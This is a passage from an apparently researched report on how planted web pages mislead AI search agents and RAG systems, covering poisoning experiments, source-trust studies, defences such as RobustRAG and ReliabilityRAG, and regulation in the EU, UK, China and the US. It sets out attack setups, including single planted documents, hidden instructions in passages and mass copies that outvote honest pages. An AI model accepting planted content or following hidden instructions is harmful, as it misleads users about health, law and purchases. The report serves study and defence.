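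In May 2026, Google updated its spam policies to confirm that trying to manipulate AI responses is against its rules, according to a post on the blog beeweststudio (2026). The post quotes Harpreet Chatha, who runs a search marketing consultancy. He sees the economic effects as the basic concern, but warns that bad information from a chatbot could also lead people to follow medical advice that makes them sicker or to break a local law. The update shows that Google takes the problem seriously, but it doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

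We can't answer that question from the political audits either, because NewsGuard, NPR and GDI tested claims about wars, governments and public figures. Commercial claims may be easier to plant. Journalists and fact-checkers try to correct false stories about Ukraine, but they rarely check a plumber's claim to be the most reliable in town. For many local services, the only detailed pages come from the businesses themselves and from sites where they pay to be listed. A chatbot asked to recommend a plumber may therefore face a data void even if nobody has tried to deceive it.

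Google's rules also apply only to its own services, so a chatbot that searches a different index can still find a page that Google removes as spam.

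## Can a system resist false documents once it has retrieved them?

A model can reject a false page that its search returns, but in controlled experiments search agents often accept one even when they had already found, or could have found, documents that contradict it. They do much better when they search for longer or receive all the evidence at once. Developers can also filter or compare documents before the model answers, but most of these defences fail once planted documents outnumber genuine ones.

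### Which sources do models believe?

A retrieved page can contradict what the model learned in training, and no simple rule determines which to trust. If the model learned of a $15 mattress fee and the county's page lists $25, it should use the page's figure. But if a junk-removal firm's page says disposal is free, the model has good reason to doubt it, having learned that landfills usually charge for mattresses. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) reviews earlier experiments on such conflicts, in which models mostly accepted the retrieved text. Some newer models also make the opposite mistake. In about a fifth of its errors on the news test, Gemini 3 Pro overrode the evidence it had retrieved.

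Wan and colleagues studied pages that contradict each other. They collected contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and real web paragraphs arguing for each answer. They gave a model one paragraph from each side and recorded which answer it chose, then edited the paragraphs to see which changes made the model choose their answer more often. Adding scientific references or a more neutral tone made no difference or slightly reduced how often it did. Making a paragraph more obviously relevant to the question helped considerably, even when the edit added no evidence.

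The models in that study, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old. The researchers also left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models couldn't consider who had published a paragraph or when.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) directly tested how a source's publisher affects a model's answer. The researchers gave 13 open models two tables about an invented person, building or event that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The answer couldn't come from training, so they could measure how much naming a source for each table changed it. Eleven of the models gave more weight to government agencies and newspapers than to private individuals and social media users. The models also gave more weight to newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

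Repetition outweighed these preferences. When two social media users gave one answer and a government agency gave another, all 13 models favoured the social media users. The models were responding mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources, which could have been a reasonable basis for favouring the users. Their preferences shifted by an average of 34 points when two users' tables gave the same answer, 30 points when one user's table appeared twice, and only 6 points when a single table named both users.

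Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Schuster and colleagues had more success when they retrained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, and also told it to consider credibility. Together, these steps reduced the effect of repetition by nearly 80%.

These models date from 2024 and 2025 and answered without reasoning first, so leading chatbots may do better. The two versions were also equally plausible, which gave the models little basis for choosing between them. The best answer was often that the tables didn't settle the question, but most of the models rarely chose that option when the researchers offered it.

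### One false document among many true ones

The best-known early experiment with planted documents is *PoisonedRAG* (2024). The attacker could add texts to the database that a system searched, but couldn't change the model or delete anything. When the attacker planted five texts for each targeted question in a database of millions, the system gave the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that manipulation was still effective with only one planted text per question.

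Those experiments used systems that retrieve text once and then answer. A search agent should be harder to fool, because it can look for confirmation before it answers. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested this with 15,476 articles about invented worlds on 77 invented websites. The attacker placed one false article at the top of the results of the agent's first search and controlled nothing else. The agent had up to 100 rounds of searches and page visits, and the true articles remained available.

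With the false article present, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%. GPT-5 barely investigated further, averaging 6.6 uses of the search and reading tools per question, compared with 6.5 without the article. The models also remained confident in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool got 98% right without the false article and 93% with it. The human sample was small and the participants knew that the world was invented, so this comparison mainly shows that the questions were answerable.

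*DRNOISE* (2026) tested newer models on 100 tasks in which no true document states the answer outright. One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on March 31, 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent has to combine certificate records with delivery records to find the correct answer, Brindle Components. The attacker adds one document, a trade-publication review that names Orison Fabrication instead, and changes nothing else.

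| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it | Correct answers that changed to the planted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one true record in every task, so it could always check the false document against something. But it stopped searching sooner, after 4.5 searches on average instead of 7.1. When the researchers gave it the false document and all the records for each task directly, it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly, so it could weigh the evidence well when it had all of it. Its main failure was to stop searching once it found a document that contained an answer. In a search log, the missing evidence would look like a retrieval failure, even though the model chose to stop.

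The apparent source of the false claim made some difference. In the run the researchers analysed in detail, GPT-5.4 got 12 tasks right when the claim came from a trade review and 35 when it came from a hedged, anonymous forum post. Presenting the claim as an official audit report made it no more persuasive than the trade review. Only the document's own text identified it as an audit report, so the model was responding to a claim of authority that anyone could make.

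In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that write long reports by adding false documents to the search results for 100 research tasks. They counted a failure only if the final report endorsed the false conclusion. Adding one false document raised the average failure rate from 0% to 54.7%. The position of the false documents hardly mattered, as the rate was 66.2% when they were near the front of the results and 64.5% when they were near the back. Shah and Ozgur suggest that agents rely too much on the first result, but they tested only that position. If Zhu and colleagues' result holds more widely, an attacker doesn't need to reach the top of the rankings.

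Adding more false documents also had little consistent effect, which seems to conflict with the strong effect of repetition that Schuster and colleagues found. The results may differ because their models were always given a direct contradiction. Many of the false conclusions in the report-writing test concerned studies or methods that don't exist. Few honest pages would deny the existence of something nobody had heard of, so one false document may have been enough for the agent to accept a claim.

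### How realistic are these tests?

These experiments all make it easy for the false document to reach the model, so their failure rates estimate how often a model accepts a false document after retrieving it. A real attacker also has to get the document retrieved. If a false page appeared in 2% of searches on a topic, and the model accepted it half the time, it would change only about 1% of the answers.

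*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic setting, adding one unreliable page, written by a language model, after five real Google results. The 300 test cases covered misinformation, biased content, hidden advertising, harmful advice and hidden instructions to the model. GPT-4.1-mini gave the unsafe response in 90.5% of cases when it received the results of a single search. When it could call the search tool itself, the rate was 77.8%, compared with 4.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 using the same tool.

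These rates are probably higher than for typical unreliable pages, because the researchers kept only the test cases in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, had given the unsafe response. In searches they did not manipulate, content farms and similar low-quality sites supplied 4.3% of 8,933 highly ranked results. Turning on search changed an agent's yes-or-no answer to 46 of 1,000 health questions, and Dong and colleagues say these changes often made the agent more accepting of risky or unproven treatments.

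Deployed chatbots did far better in the NPR and NewsGuard test than the agents did in *DRNOISE*, probably because many of the planted stories already had published corrections. When *DRNOISE* replaced one set of indirect records with a report that stated the true answer, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63. The agent results are therefore most relevant to questions that nobody has answered directly, such as which of several suppliers meets a particular set of conditions.

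True documents can also mislead an agent. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted true documents that answered slightly different questions, and accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average.

### Warnings, filters and longer searches

Dong and colleagues found that the simplest defence, warning the model that some pages may be unreliable, barely helped. Having GPT-4.1-mini check each page separately and remove suspicious ones worked better. This check caught only 44.2% of the unreliable pages but roughly halved the rate of unsafe responses. It helped because the same model, when answering the user, often failed to act on signs of unreliability it had detected.

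Specific instructions can help much more than general ones. In *DRNOISE*, a general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28, while instructions that distinguished summaries from the underlying records raised it to 64 or 67, depending on the wording. The researchers wrote those instructions knowing that the false document was always a summary, so a developer who didn't know what form an attack would take should expect a smaller gain.

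Making an agent search more can also help. When Dong and colleagues let GPT-4.1-mini choose how often to search, up to a limit of three, six or nine searches, about 74% of its responses were unsafe at each limit. When they forced it to use every search, the rate was 49.9% with three searches and 36.7% with nine. The extra searches make every answer slower and more expensive, including the great majority that no attacker has targeted.

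Zhu and colleagues tried instructing the agent to confirm important claims with independent sources, and having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim. Each defence reduced the number of false conclusions, but some remained even when both were used. The second agent searched the same contaminated collection as the first, so it could come across the false document again.

### Lists of approved sources

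Wan and colleagues suggested limiting retrieval to trustworthy sources. This is most practical when a few institutions publish nearly all the relevant information. For example, a chatbot that answers questions about a country's tax rules could search only the tax authority's website and the official text of the law.

For general questions, the main cost is lost coverage. Suppose that, for 100 questions, an open search finds a good page for 70, a misleading page for 10 and nothing useful for 20. A list of approved sites removes all ten misleading pages, but also removes the only good page for eight questions. If the model believes whatever it finds and otherwise abstains, the list changes its results from 70 right answers, 10 false ones and 20 abstentions to 62 right answers, no false ones and 38 abstentions. If a right answer is worth one point, an abstention nothing and a false answer minus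 *h* points, the list is worth having when:

$$62 > 70-10h$$

That is true whenever *h* is above 0.8. By this standard, the list would help with medical questions, where a false answer can do serious harm, but might not help with film recommendations. The numbers are invented, and the list would do worse if the model guessed when it found nothing instead of abstaining.

A list of approved sites is less likely to include a county's website, a local newspaper or a new specialist blog than a national newspaper, so it would remove most coverage from topics that already have little. A list of blocked sites removes less coverage but also catches fewer false documents. GDI's block on known propaganda sites hardly changed how often Claude agreed with false claims.

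Credibility scores are a more flexible alternative, since a low-scoring page can still contribute. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) has the model answer from each source separately and gives more weight to answers from more reliable sources. If the county's website counts as five votes and an unknown website as one, its answer beats a false answer from four planted pages but loses to one from six. The method needs more computing power as the number of sources grows.

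A reliability score has to belong to the website that published a page, because the system can verify the website, while the page's text can easily imitate an audit report or claim to quote a famous magazine. Even then, a new website has no record to base a score on, and a good score doesn't guarantee that a particular article is right, as the cargo-plane story on News.com.au showed. Schuster and colleagues also warn that interest groups can capture institutions, and that people from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official account.

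### Answering from each passage separately

If a model reads ten passages together, one planted passage can influence the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence called RobustRAG that prevents this. The model answers the question from each passage separately, so a planted passage can change only one of the answers that the system then combines.

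For a multiple-choice question, the system can simply count votes. Suppose that *c* honest passages support the right answer, *w* honest passages support the leading wrong answer, and an attacker plants *k* passages. The worst case is that all the planted passages support the leading wrong answer, so the right answer is certain to win only if:

$$c>w+k$$

The right answer wins by five votes to three when *c* = 5, *w* = 1 and *k* = 2, but loses by four votes to six when *c* = 4, *w* = 1 and *k* = 5. In the second case, it would still lose by four votes to five even if the planted passages supported a wrong answer that no honest passage mentioned.

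Planted passages also displace honest ones. If a system reads ten passages and five are planted, it reads only five honest ones, however many the web contains. Each planted passage can therefore add a vote for the wrong answer and remove one from the right answer. To guarantee a correct result against two planted passages in ten, Xiang and colleagues check that the right answer leads by more than two votes among the eight highest-ranked honest passages.

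Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG counts how many of the separate answers contain each keyword. It discards the rare keywords and has the model write a final answer from the rest.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG, a defence against planted passages, on small models with 100 questions about the news, retrieving ten passages for each from Google. With the defence, Mistral 7B got 81% of multiple-choice questions right when there was no attack. For 71% of the questions, they could prove that it would answer correctly whatever a single planted passage contained. With short free-text answers, it got 71% right without an attack, and the guarantee covered 38% of the questions. When they actually planted one passage containing false information, it got 72% of the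 free-text questions right, well above the guaranteed 38%, compared with 16% without the defence. The guarantee disappeared when five of the ten passages were planted.

RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system to answer. It also loses information, because keywords are a poor substitute for the original passages when the answer is long. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) was designed to fix this. Like RobustRAG, it answers from each passage separately, but it uses those answers only to identify which passages contradict each other. It then keeps the largest set of passages that agree, favouring higher-ranked ones in a tie, and has the model read that set together.

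One experiment compared several defences using GPT-4o-mini and ten passages, one of which contained hidden instructions to give a particular answer. According to *DenialRAG* (2026), InstructRAG tells the model to be sceptical, while AstuteRAG has it reconcile the passages with its own knowledge. The table shows accuracy on news questions and a score out of 100 for writing biographies.

| Defence | News, no attack | News, planted passage first | News, planted passage tenth | Biographies, no attack |
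|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 49% | 64% | 81.0 |
| InstructRAG | 68% | 56% | 52% | 61.9 |
| AstuteRAG | 60% | 45% | 61% | 59.1 |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% | 61.2 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% | 80.1 |

RobustRAG protected the news answers well, but its biographies were about 20 points worse than an undefended system's. ReliabilityRAG avoided nearly all of that loss. Shen and colleagues report similar results when the planted passage contained a false claim instead of instructions.

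Favouring higher-ranked passages makes sense when search engines rank reliable pages highly. On an obscure topic, it could help the attacker, because if the system finds one genuine page and one planted page that contradict each other, it keeps whichever ranks higher.

More recent defences also depend on honest passages being in the majority. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which looks for a consensus among passages, reports the lowest rate of successful attacks in most of its tests. In one test, it also reports no loss of accuracy when there is no attack. *PRA-RAG* (2026) retrieves eight texts by default, of which it plants one (20%, rounded down). *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reviews methods for combining inputs when some may be corrupt and notes that all these methods get worse once most inputs are corrupt.

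### Copies and independent confirmation

Mass-produced copies are a serious problem for voting, because an attacker can increase *k* much more easily than honest writers can increase *c*. The number of honest pages depends on how many people have investigated a topic, whereas the Pravda network can publish the same claim on about 150 websites. If a search for an obscure claim returns six of its pages and four honest ones, the false claim wins the vote, even though all six pages come from one organisation. Limiting each website to one vote wouldn't help, because the copies are on different sites.

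Voting can also give the wrong answer when nobody is attacking the system. Suppose a search for the mattress fee finds three old pages that say $15 and the county's new schedule, which says $25. The model reads each page separately, so it can't compare their dates, and $15 wins by three votes to one.

The method is even less suitable for questions that require several documents. In the *DRNOISE* tasks, no single true record states the answer, so a model reading the records one at a time would have to say that it didn't know for each true one. The only answer would then come from the false document. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer, and suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones first.

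A better system would count independent sources instead of pages. *GuardRAG* (2026) does part of this by removing duplicates, grouping similar passages and discarding groups that look suspicious. But it may miss a small number of planted passages if they don't form a recognisable group, and it can mistake honest pages that agree closely for a coordinated attack. For example, if ten newspapers print the same agency report about an earthquake, their articles will be nearly identical and probably correct.

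Removing copies also reduces the number of votes for the correct answer. Every accurate page about the landfill fee takes it directly or indirectly from the county, so a system that counted only independent sources would give the correct fee one vote. An attacker's invented fee would also get one vote, however many websites repeated it. To break the tie, the system has to give the county's current schedule more weight than any number of other pages, because the county sets the fee.

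## Which laws and rules already cover the retrieval part of AI systems?

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how carefully to screen the pages their chatbots retrieve. The European Union, the United Kingdom and China have rules that apply to parts of the retrieval pipeline, and courts in Germany and the United States have begun to rule on false AI answers. None of these rules sets a standard for how accurate the retrieved pages must be.

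| Rule | What it reaches | Main requirement | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Search service | Assess and reduce systemic risks | European Commission |
| EU AI Act | Models, and systems built on them | Document models, evaluate the most powerful ones, and meet further duties for high-risk uses | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities |
| UK publisher requirement | Google's use of web pages in AI | Let publishers opt out, and attribute content accurately | Competition and Markets Authority |
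| UK fair ranking requirement | Google's ranking, including in AI summaries | Use objective, non-discriminatory criteria | Competition and Markets Authority |
| Defamation law in Germany and the US | Published answer | Withdraw or pay for false statements that damage a reputation | Courts, if the injured party sues |
| China's generative AI measures | Model and published answer | Take steps to make answers accurate and reliable | Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies |

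### The European Union

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's systemic risks, pay for independent audits, give researchers access to data and publish transparency reports. It has until January 2027 to comply with these additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Since 2024, ChatGPT had been subject only to the general obligations for search engines.

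The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites. Vermeulen and Lemoine therefore say the new duties apply to ChatGPT's search function. On that reading, the duties would cover an outdated fee that ChatGPT retrieved from an old page, but not the same fee produced from its training data. The Commission's announcement doesn't make this distinction, and Vermeulen and Lemoine expect many such questions to remain open until supervision begins.

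The European Commission names illegal content, elections, public security, fundamental rights, minors and users' health as areas of systemic risk. Source quality can affect several of these risks, though it is not on the list itself. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires companies to consider how their algorithms affect the risks and whether anyone is deliberately manipulating the service. Article 35 lists testing and adapting algorithms as one way to reduce the risks. OpenAI therefore has a good legal reason to test how often ChatGPT retrieves the Pravda network's pages about an election, but no comparable reason to test whether it finds current landfill fees. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules.

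The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets separate duties for models and for the systems that companies build on them. The developer of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. That summary does not cover pages the model retrieves later. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them for systemic risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice that developers can follow to meet these duties names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It does not list ordinary factual errors as a systemic risk.

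Most duties for AI systems depend on how the system is used. A chatbot has to make clear that it is an AI. Systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, have to be suitably accurate and resist attempts to corrupt their training data or trick them with crafted inputs. A planted document is arguably such an input, but a chatbot that answers questions about the news or local services is not normally high-risk.

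According to the AI Act's preamble, a chatbot that searches the web and combines the results into one answer may count as a search engine under the DSA. If a model is built into a very large search engine, the preamble presumes that complying with the DSA also meets the AI Act's corresponding risk duties, unless the model creates significant risks that the DSA doesn't cover. The DSA is thus the more important of the two laws for web retrieval. Neither law specifically requires anyone to test source quality.

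A third EU law, the Digital Markets Act, could improve what some chatbots find. Search Engine Journal reports that a July 2026 decision allows chatbots with search functions to qualify for access to Google's search data. This might raise evidence recall for a company with a weaker search system, but the access is meant to promote competition, and it doesn't correct false information on the pages a chatbot finds.

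### Google search in the United Kingdom

Under a 2024 law, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can set conduct requirements for companies with "strategic market status". It gave Google that status in general search in October 2025 and imposed two requirements in June 2026. Both cover AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search feature, but not ChatGPT or Claude.

Under the first requirement, set out in the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must explain how it uses publishers' search content in generative AI, attribute that content clearly and accurately, and let publishers control that use. Publishers will be able to keep their pages out of AI answers while staying in Google's ordinary results, which they could not do by blocking Google's search crawler. Most of these duties start six months after June 3, 2026, and controls for individual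 pages start three months after that, according to the CMA's full decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026).

The new controls could make Google's AI answers less accurate if many reliable publishers withdraw their pages, because the answers would then rely more on the pages that remain. But the CMA expects the controls to strengthen publishers' position in negotiations with Google, so some may license their content instead of withholding it.

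The attribution duty is close to a groundedness requirement, and it is partly meant to help users check whether an answer is true. But a summary could repeat a false claim and still comply, as long as it accurately attributed the claim and linked to the page.

In its consultation, the CMA originally proposed that Google should ensure and measure the factuality of its AI answers. Google replied that it already had an incentive to be accurate and that factuality information would mainly help people trying to manipulate its systems. The CMA dropped the reference to factuality metrics, partly because readers couldn't compare Google's figures with those of competitors that published none. It also had no evidence that Google was less accurate than comparable services. Google must still explain how it ensures and measures factuality, so the public should learn something about its methods but not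 necessarily its error rates.

The objection about comparison is reasonable against a rule that binds one company, but it would be much weaker against a rule that required every company with a large chatbot to publish results from the same test.

Publishers also asked for a formal process to correct misattributed content. The CMA rejected this as too burdensome, because Google might have to handle complaints from a significant fraction of the several billion websites in its index. It pointed instead to Google's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and to publishers' ability to withdraw an affected page. Withdrawing the page would stop Google from misquoting it but also remove a correct source.

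The second requirement, described in the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), is that Google must rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) gives relevance and quality as examples of such criteria. Some respondents wanted "objective" to mean standards that outsiders could verify, but the CMA decided the word was clear enough without a definition. Google can therefore rank an accurate page below an inaccurate one without breaching the requirement, provided it applied its criteria fairly.

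Google must also give at least 30 business days' notice of important ranking changes if publishers can act to reduce the effect on their ranking, and at least 15 for other significant changes that Google can explain. The CMA says an existing Google policy on the abuse of websites' reputations would probably have needed the longer notice. A new policy against planted pages might need it too, which would give manipulators about six weeks to adapt. Google warned that delays could expose users to more spam. The CMA had proposed 30 business days for all important changes but cut this to 15 for those that publishers can't act on, partly to avoid delaying improvements for users. Google may also withhold details that could help people manipulate results.

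Publishers can complain about the wider effects of a ranking change, and Google must notify the CMA if at least 50 different publishers do so within 30 business days. This process excludes complaints that are only about how one publisher ranks relative to another. A local council could not use the process solely because its fee schedule ranked below a junk-removal firm's advertisement.

### Court rulings on false AI answers

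A court in Munich has held Google directly responsible for false statements in an AI Overview. According to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*, when people searched for the German publisher Verlagshaus24, or its subsidiary GeraMond, together with "scam", the overview said the company was known for dubious business practices and listed features of the supposed scam, such as subscription traps. It had confused the publishers with other companies.

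The court ordered Google to stop making the statements. Each violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. The ruling is preliminary, as the Australian university UTS (2026) notes in a commentary.

American courts have not gone as far. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case over a false ChatGPT answer. The evidence showed that ChatGPT had shown the user warnings about possible errors, and the court found that a reasonable reader in the user's position would not have taken the answer as fact. The plaintiff, Walters, also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had reason to know that this particular answer would probably be false.

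Judge Adams (2026) let another case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, continue in Delaware on July 24, 2026. Robert Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, is suing Google over 22 statements by its AI tools, including false reports that women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had a criminal record. Google had asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged that other people received the statements, that Google acted with "actual malice", or that he suffered the kind of harm Tennessee law requires. Public figures have to prove actual malice in American defamation cases, which means showing that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

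Adams rejected all three arguments but did not find Google liable. At this stage, a Delaware court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the claim could possibly succeed. Adams therefore accepted, for now, that the AI had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users, a claim the AI itself had generated. The ruling also doesn't decide whether an AI's output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for its motion that it can.

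The ruling's most useful part for future cases concerns warnings. Starbuck says Google's legal department received two letters from him before the AI made any of the 22 statements. If the letters identified the falsehoods, and the people responsible could have corrected them but didn't, that could be evidence of actual malice. A company may therefore face more risk from a false answer once someone has reported it, whether the error came from the model or a web page.

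The *Starbuck* ruling leaves open whether Section 230 protects AI answers. Under this 1996 American law, courts don't treat an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, so a search engine is generally not liable for the pages it links to. The protection doesn't extend to content that the service helped create or develop. Google did not rely on Section 230 in its *Starbuck* motion, and the *Walters* ruling was based on defamation law.

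If a chatbot quotes a false page word for word, its developer can argue under Section 230 that the page's author provided the information. That argument is weaker if the model combines several pages in its own words, and weaker still if it invents the claim. Section 230 might therefore protect a company from liability for poor retrieval but not for claims its model makes up.

The courts in the German and American cases haven't yet decided who is responsible when a chatbot accurately repeats a defamatory web page, because neither case raises that question. The overview in the Munich case attached accusations to the wrong companies, and Starbuck alleges that Google's AI invented its sources.

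### China's action against planted content

China has acted most directly against people who publish pages to influence chatbots. On March 15, 2026, an annual consumer rights broadcast showed how marketers influence chatbots this way. *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (Caixin Global, 2026) describes how an industry insider invented a fitness wristband with impossible technical features and used special software to produce more than ten fake articles about it. Within days, two AI models ranked the wristband highly. Regulators and experts issued warnings after the broadcast (Cheng, *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, 2026).

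On April 30, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, announced a four-month campaign against AI misuse. The official summary, Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026), mentions disinformation and the security of training data, but not planted pages. MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) confirms that the campaign covered "AI data poisoning". An apparent English version of the notice, on the site GMT8 Press, lists forging authoritative data and malicious marketing through generative engine optimisation under data poisoning.

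The Ministry of State Security has also warned about the practice, which it considers a threat to national security as well as to consumers. According to Huanqiu's *污染数据、操控榜单 你信任的AI可能已被“投毒”!* (roughly, "the AI you trust may already have been poisoned"), AI systems pick up false pages in training and during retrieval. The ministry says even a small amount of false content can become a standard answer.

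A four-month campaign can shut down offenders but doesn't create a lasting standard for retrieval. China's permanent rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, are broader. They require providers to take effective steps to make generated content more accurate and reliable, and they hold providers legally responsible as producers of online content. This makes it harder for a provider to blame the page it retrieved. But the rules are also part of a system of state censorship, in which the authorities decide what counts as harmful information, so enforcing them wouldn't necessarily make answers more truthful.

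### One false answer under these rules

Suppose a company tries the wristband scheme for real. It publishes ten articles about a sensor that can't exist, a chatbot retrieves them and recommends the wristband, and a customer buys one. All four jurisdictions ban deceptive commercial claims, so the company is responsible in each of them. But the customer may be unable to find the company, especially if it operates from abroad.

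In the EU, the AI Act would be little help, because a shopping recommendation is not normally a high-risk use. If the chatbot was ChatGPT, then from January 2027 the Commission could ask whether OpenAI had adequately assessed the risk of such manipulation, but a single false recommendation wouldn't prove that it hadn't. The Digital Services Act lets users seek compensation, but the customer would have to show that OpenAI had broken its duties under that act, not just that the answer was wrong.

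The DSA's stricter duties would not apply to a chatbot with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They probably wouldn't apply to a company that only sold search results to AI developers, since it would have few users of its own. A chatbot that searched only a shop's product documents wouldn't count as a search engine.

In the UK, the CMA's two requirements would apply only to an answer from Google. Even then, Google could comply by ranking the fake articles with its usual criteria and linking to them clearly. The Online Safety Act fits deliberate fraud better. It requires search services to limit users' exposure to illegal content, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, has said chatbots that search several websites can count as search services. Ofcom would assess whether the service took proportionate precautions, not whether every answer was correct.

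In the US, the customer couldn't sue for defamation, because the answer didn't damage anyone's reputation. If the customer sued the chatbot's developer for negligence or under consumer protection law, the developer would probably raise Section 230 as a defence, and could argue that it only passed on the seller's claims. If the fake articles had also accused a rival manufacturer of fraud, the rival could sue for defamation, but the same defence might apply. In China, the regulator could pursue both the seller and the chatbot's provider.

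Responsibility is even harder to assign if the bad page is an honest mistake. Suppose a local authority forgets to take down the page with its old $15 mattress fee. A chatbot reports that fee, with a correct link, and a resident arrives at the landfill $10 short. There is no fraud to prosecute, no damaged reputation and no systemic risk, and the attribution is accurate. Of all these rules, only China's general duty to improve accuracy clearly covers this answer, and it doesn't specify how accurate a chatbot has to be.

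## Should retrieval pipelines be overseen separately from models?

Auditors have good reasons to measure retrieval pipelines separately from models, but the argument for separate rules is weaker. A pipeline can get worse while the model stays the same, and outsiders may not be able to tell. But the model writes the queries and determines which pages the answer relies on, so a regulator that examined only the pipeline would miss many causes of false answers.

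The case for separate oversight has four premises. The first is that many false answers start in retrieval. The second is that indexes and rankings change without a new model, so tests before a model's release miss the changes. The third is that auditors can measure retrieval separately from the model, and the fourth is that outsiders can't yet see enough to do so.

### How many failures start in retrieval?

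The news test by Suzgun and colleagues supports the claim that retrieval causes many false answers, since 71.5% of the errors had retrieval labels. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its annotators examined 1,243 failed attempts by eight open models at hard research questions, looking for the earliest decision that led to each failure. Failure to find the decisive evidence was the main problem in only 22.8% of the attempts. The most common problem (27.2%) was mishandling candidate answers, for example by settling on one that fitted only the most obvious clues. In 25.0% of the failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in text the agent had retrieved.

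Missing evidence accounted for 29–33% of failures among the agents that searched least and 16–19% among those that searched most. Retrieval may therefore explain a smaller share of failures as agents search more.

The methods of both studies affect these results. Liang and colleagues' annotators had to blame each failure on a decision by the agent, never on the search tool, and the researchers kept only failures whose cause was visible in the log. If the index lacked the right page, the annotators would probably have blamed the agent's query or left the case out. Suzgun and colleagues' labels have the opposite bias, because a badly written query can be labeled a retrieval error. The claim is more convincing for short questions about the news than for long research tasks.

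### Changes between model releases

There is strong evidence that a chatbot's sources change while its model stays the same. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 651 questions about American home internet service every day for 90 days, using the same named model for each. They compared the pattern of citations within each website across two-week periods. For ChatGPT, periods two weeks apart shared 40% of the variation, and periods ten weeks apart shared 14%. The figures were 47% and 29% for Gemini, and 22% and 0% for Perplexity, which rarely cited anything.

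Changes to the pages are unlikely to explain such shifts. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) found that websites' shares of citations fluctuated widely even when the cited pages' content was largely stable.

The mix of sources can also change suddenly. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from 3.83% to 0.52% within days in August. Promptwatch, the company that supplied the figures, monitors AI answers. It didn't know the cause and couldn't rule out a fault in its own data. A change to the model could have had the same effect.

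A test in June is a poor guide to the sources that users will get in September. The change may be harmless, since a chatbot can replace one good page with another, and none of these studies measured accuracy. In *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul (2025) argue that tests before release can't fully capture how retrieval and other parts of a deployed system interact. This is a good argument for repeating tests after release, but it doesn't show that they have to examine retrieval separately, because repeated checks of final answers would also detect a rise in errors.

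### Can auditors measure retrieval on its own?

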